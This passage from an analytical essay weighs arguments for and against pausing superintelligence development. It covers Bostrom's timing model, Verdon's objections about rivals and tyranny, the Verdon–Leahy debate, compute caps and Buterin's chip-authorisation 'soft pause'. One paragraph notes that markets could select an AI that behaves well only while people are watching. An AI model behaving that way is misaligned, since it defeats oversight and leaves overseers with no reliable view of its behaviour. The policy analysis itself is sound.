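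More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive, and his answer is much closer to Andreessen's. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day as it is. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

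(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but most other proposals are for a delay. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of his scenarios, it is best to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking 2023 was too early to slow down.

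Bostrom's model probably makes short waits look worse than they are. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That fits people living 40 more years on average, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people die old. This can change whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the risk at launch is 5%, and a year of safety research would lower it to 4%. The chance of surviving the launch rises from 95% to 96%, a relative gain of about 1%. That gain outweighs the true average chance of dying during the wait, about 0.75%, but not the model's 2.5%.

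Bostrom also makes two concessions that weaken the case for hurrying. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials. And if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90% without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years. A pause that exempted medical AI could therefore reduce the number of lives lost by waiting longer. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best date all things considered depends on other important factors, including the existential risk to future generations, which he left out.

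### Whether a pause could end

The argument from delay becomes much stronger if a short pause would turn into a very long one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire and calls the result a "permaban". *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an economic reason to expect something like it. Wolajacy argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward, Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) and growing investment. Investment works faster, but it depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would stop this "flywheel", which would be difficult to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

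This argument is stronger than Andreessen's because it can succeed even if AI is dangerous. It implies a larger value for t, the expected length of the pause, in the break-even formula. If a pause planned for one year has a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, its expected length is 2.9 years, and the break-even point rises from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. If the pause is certain to last 20 years, the break-even point is about 15 points.

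But even on wolajacy's premises, the winter would probably end. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same money would buy a hundred times as much after about 13 years. And a boom that depends on investor sentiment can end without a pause. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that part of the dot-com bubble may have arisen because investors overestimated how much of an innovation's value the company behind it could keep. If AI companies also keep only about 2% of that value, their investors may be disappointed whatever governments do.

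The design of the pause also matters. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company stops training stronger models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. The company would keep its team and revenue during the pause, though some investors might leave. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week November delay, but that is weak evidence of how markets would react to a year-long halt across the industry.

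Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks there is little risk that a pause in AI development would last an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample, since the United States has built very few reactors since the 1980s even though the technology's advantages have been well known for decades. But Americans could burn coal and gas instead, whereas nothing else offers what people expect from superintelligence. Competition would also push companies and countries to restart, unless the pause was strict enough to hold all of them back.

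## Rivals, enforcement and tyranny: the debate between Verdon and Leahy

Verdon thinks any pause strict enough to hold back every competitor would be dangerous. He argues that rivals would ignore a pause and that enforcing one would lead to tyranny. These arguments are in slight tension, since the first depends on enforcement failing and the second on it succeeding. But safety advocates have to answer both, because rivals could keep developing AI under a loose pause, and stopping them would require control over chips and models everywhere.

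### Rivals who would not stop

Verdon made the argument about rivals in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. John Greer, who was making a documentary with Hsu, asked whether Verdon would want China to pause too if the United States did. Verdon didn't answer directly, but said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is "too much upside". Earlier, Hsu had predicted that a region that slowed AI down would become irrelevant if another developed it without restraint, an idea Verdon calls "accelerate or die".

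How much upside there is depends on what the rival's leaders believe. Suppose a government values winning at G, counts a catastrophe as a loss of L, and gives catastrophe a probability p. Compared with a world where nobody builds superintelligence, secretly building it is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) · G > p · L

If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, cheating is no longer worthwhile once p, the chance of catastrophe, is above about 9%. A government that shared the safety advocates' fears would therefore keep a deal if everyone else did. But if it expected others to cheat, it would have less to lose by cheating too, since the catastrophe might happen anyway. Two governments with these fears could therefore keep a deal if each could check that the other was complying, while governments without them would also need to fear penalties.

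Verdon detests the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he says have no utility, whereas intelligence creates order. AI's usefulness does make it harder to control, because every month of a pause costs somebody money. But nuclear treaties also cover a useful technology. Uranium enriched to 3–5% fuels power stations, uranium enriched to about 90% makes bombs, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons run reactors if they accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Verdon's suspicion also has some support. Iraq joined the treaty but ran a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had not yet built a bomb.

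The argument is strongest against a pause by one country. It largely does not apply to Amodei's plan, under which democracies would slow down only as much as their lead allows.

### Who would check the enforcers

In the interview, Hsu laid out the tyranny argument, and Verdon accepted it. If even one country, such as Singapore, kept building AI, it would win, so controls would have to cover the whole world. That would require a world government with power over the laboratories, and the people who ran it could then control everyone else. Verdon added that they would have to monitor "every ounce of compute", watch for anyone trying to build a computer in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge.

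He doesn't think good intentions would help, since concentrated power attracts people who want it for themselves. He called Amodei a good person but thought someone less honest could take over his company. He also thought Anthropic's recent clash with the Trump administration proved the point, because in his telling the company had lost control of its own model.

Verdon had given another reason in the February 2024 talk that AlphaGrowth transcribed. He expects governments and large companies to use AI to steer what people think, and believes that people can resist only with AI of their own. He therefore argues that the gap in AI power between institutions and individuals must stay small. By 2026 he wanted to extend the First Amendment to "synthetic speech" and to add a Second Amendment for computing power, an idea that had already been the headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

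Verdon's comparison with guns helps his opponents, perhaps more than he intends. American law has required owners to register machine guns since 1934, has barred civilians from buying newly made ones since 1986, and doesn't let individuals keep nuclear weapons. Verdon asks only for a smaller gap in computing power, not for everyone to have a supercomputer. A rule that restricted clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips but left individuals alone would fit his analogy quite well, and it would mostly bind the large companies whose power worries him.

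Verdon proposes that the market, rather than an authority, keep AI safe. He told his 2024 audience that people have already aligned corporations, which are smarter than any individual and can design a headset that no one could design alone. He said a malicious AI would "die" because companies wouldn't give it processors and customers wouldn't pay for it. He compared this to the way wolves became dogs.

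Corporations are weaker evidence than he suggests. They consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or go to prison, and they are restrained by courts as well as customers. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, and the British government, not the market, ended its rule in 1858. Dog breeders could always get rid of an animal that bit them. Markets also select for behaviour that customers can see, so an AI that behaved well only while people were watching would still be selected.

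Verdon has softened his position on regulation. In 2026 he said he had once wanted no centralisation at all but now thought some balance was important. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, the people there should make only simple choices, as the Federal Reserve does. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but wants none until people work out "how this technology truly works". In 2024 he had mocked safety advocates for wanting to shut AI down until they understood it, saying "you'll never know". If that is right, his condition for regulation will never be met. A cap on the computing power used for training is also about as close as AI policy gets to the single, simple control he would allow.

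Safety advocates can also reply that racing itself concentrates power. Verdon seems to agree, since he says Anthropic is obsessed with building a "singleton", one AI that dominates all others, and seems to be on the edge of succeeding. Anthropic reached that position without a pause, and under an administration whose AI policy he approves of. He blames the company's beliefs and says there was no market demand for such a system. But when a better model attracts more customers, whose money pays for an even better model, markets can produce a dominant company whatever its beliefs.

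### The debate of February 2024

The day before the audio talk, Machine Learning Street Talk released *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source language models, and was running the AI safety company Conjecture. They spent the first hour mostly on principles before turning to AI.

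Verdon and Leahy started by debating whether governments should ever ban a technology. Verdon took a long time to answer but conceded that some bans might be justified. *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a set of notes by a viewer who felt "somewhat closer to e/acc", described this as the only concrete thing either man had said in an hour. The concession is significant because, if some bans are justified, Verdon can't reject a ban on superintelligence on principle and has to show why AI is not an exception.

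The next example, leaded petrol, is difficult for anyone who trusts markets to remove bad products. Lead made engines run better, so drivers were happy to buy it, while everyone else breathed the fumes. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but the United States didn't finish removing it from petrol for cars until 1996, and the last country, Algeria, stopped selling it in 2021. Governments, rather than customers, ended its use. An accelerationist can answer that the world did eventually notice and correct the mistake, so the argument needed an example of a mistake that could not be corrected.

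That example was the false vacuum. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might in principle push a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Leahy and Verdon discussed what people should do if someone had a device that could trigger this, and whether to hide it.

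Leahy also used the device to attack e/acc's goal. When Verdon said that the movement was about maximising free energy, Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the vacuum, since that would release an enormous amount of energy. Some online commenters thought this was bad faith, because nobody in e/acc wants to destroy the universe. Another commenter thought Leahy had argued very poorly overall but defended this question. Verdon says he derives his values from physics, and an equation has no exceptions for edge cases, even where they would be reasonable.

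The best answer is probably that free energy is energy available for work, and nobody would be left to do any work after a vacuum collapse. Verdon's later wording reflects this. He told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", roughly how long it lasts. That goal rules out causing a vacuum collapse, but it also means that he should give great weight to a small risk of ending civilisation. He can still disagree with Leahy by denying that the risk exists, or by counting a civilisation of machines as a continuation of ours.

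According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who made detailed notes on the debate, Verdon also clearly admitted at one point that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. Safety advocates can then ask how much growth he would give up for the other things, which is a question about trade-offs rather than physics.

In the second hour of their MLStreetTalk debate, Verdon and Leahy discussed war and whether the F-16 fighter jet's designs should be open source. A jet's blueprints are useless without factories, test pilots and a lot of money, but anyone who can rent enough processors can run a copy of an AI model the same day. Secrecy therefore matters more for a dangerous model than for a dangerous aeroplane, though Verdon would add that a state with exclusive use of either is also a danger.

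The debate then turned to offence and defence. In 2026 Verdon restated his view that the antidote to harmful AI is better AI that strengthens computer systems and biology against attack. This works if defenders with equal AI can keep up with attackers, which varies by field. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to every customer within hours. But in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and countries such as Britain and the United States did not begin vaccinating the public until December. Better AI might shorten that delay, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

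Verdon and Leahy spent only about seven minutes specifically on what Leahy would do, then more than half an hour on institutions and regulation. Leahy's most important point was that peaceful competition already depends on enforced limits. Companies compete on price instead of burning down each other's warehouses because the state would stop the arson, by force if necessary. On this view, a limit on AI would extend an arrangement that markets already rely on. This leaves open Verdon's question about who checks the enforcer, although democracies have partial answers in courts, elections and a free press.

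Verdon objected mildly to Leahy's wording during the debate, but afterwards on Twitter he treated the remark as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thought this was nonsense, since Leahy had described how laws work and hadn't threatened anyone or urged violence. But he thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by talking about force at all.

Even some people who shared Leahy's concerns thought he debated badly. One complaint was that he made Verdon define a goal and then pushed it to an absurd extreme, which left little time to discuss AI. Mowshowitz was kinder to Leahy and complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones. Verdon has since partly explained this, telling Hsu that he deliberately made Beff Jezos the opposite pole to AI safety because nuanced posts get fewer readers, even if his own opinions might lie somewhere in between. His concessions in the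 debate may be a better guide to his views than his tweets.

### How long a limit on computing power would last

The amount of surveillance a pause requires depends mainly on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. At the moment the most capable models need huge data centres full of specialised chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features on those chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, and satellites can spot a building that uses as much electricity as a city. The count would be incomplete, because smugglers have got Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls and China is developing its own. Still, a data centre of that size is much harder to hide than Verdon implies when he says "secretly".

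The trouble is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous system now needs k times as much computing as the law allows, and the requirement halves every h months. The limit then keeps the system out of reach for

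t = h · log₂(k)

| Computing needed now, relative to the limit | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 100 times | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

If chips also halved in price every two years, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would halve every six months on the middle estimate. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford.

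These numbers are rough, but the direction is clear enough. Epoch AI's data ended in 2023, and AI systems that help with research could speed up the trend, while a pause that stopped the largest experiments would probably slow it. To keep a limit effective, governments would have to lower it repeatedly, each time watching more companies, universities and eventually individuals. Verdon's warning about basements is exaggerated as an objection to a one-year pause, but it is a serious objection to a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

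### Positions between the two camps

Buterin shares much of Verdon's fear of concentrated power but not his indifference to which technologies advance. His proposal, d/acc, favours protective technologies such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, which make attacks harder without giving anyone control over others. This would reduce the need for surveillance, but it offers less protection against an attacking AI that can outthink the defenders.

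In January 2025 Buterin also suggested a way to enforce a pause without trusting one government. His "soft pause", a fallback in case legal liability proved too weak, would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies. These bodies would have to authorise every chip or none, so they couldn't switch off their rivals' machines and keep their own running. This is the best direct reply to Verdon's question about who checks the enforcers, but a government might still secretly make chips that run without authorisation, and the three bodies could refuse to end the pause. It is also a version of the hardware control that Verdon called "really awful" in 2024.

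Mowshowitz discussed the dangers of spreading AI widely in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* in August 2026, where he compared a world with one dominant AI to a world with many. If one AI dominates, everything depends on who controls it, or on its goals if nobody does. Having many AIs keeps any single owner from dictating to the rest, but competition may push owners to hand over more decisions to AI, because those who insist on human approval fall behind. Verdon's preferred balance of power prevents the tyranny he describes, but it doesn't prevent this handover of decisions. Mowshowitz also argued for pacing development and doubted that modest prudence would be enough.

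According to the Modern CTO Podcast, Leahy led the company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A ban only on superintelligence would leave most AI unrestricted, so it avoids some of Verdon's objections to a general slowdown. But it would have to last much longer than a pause, which makes the falling cost of training a bigger problem for Leahy than for Amodei.

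Slowing AI development can appeal to people who want it to go fast. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that means haste causes mistakes that waste time. Accelerationists have a practical reason to take this argument seriously, since a major AI disaster could lead to a much longer and harsher halt than anything Amodei proposes.

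Companies that want to slow down together may face legal trouble. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. If the plaintiffs win, a voluntary slowdown will become much riskier for the companies, and coordination will depend more on governments. Verdon told Hsu that governments are the last people he wants in charge of AI.
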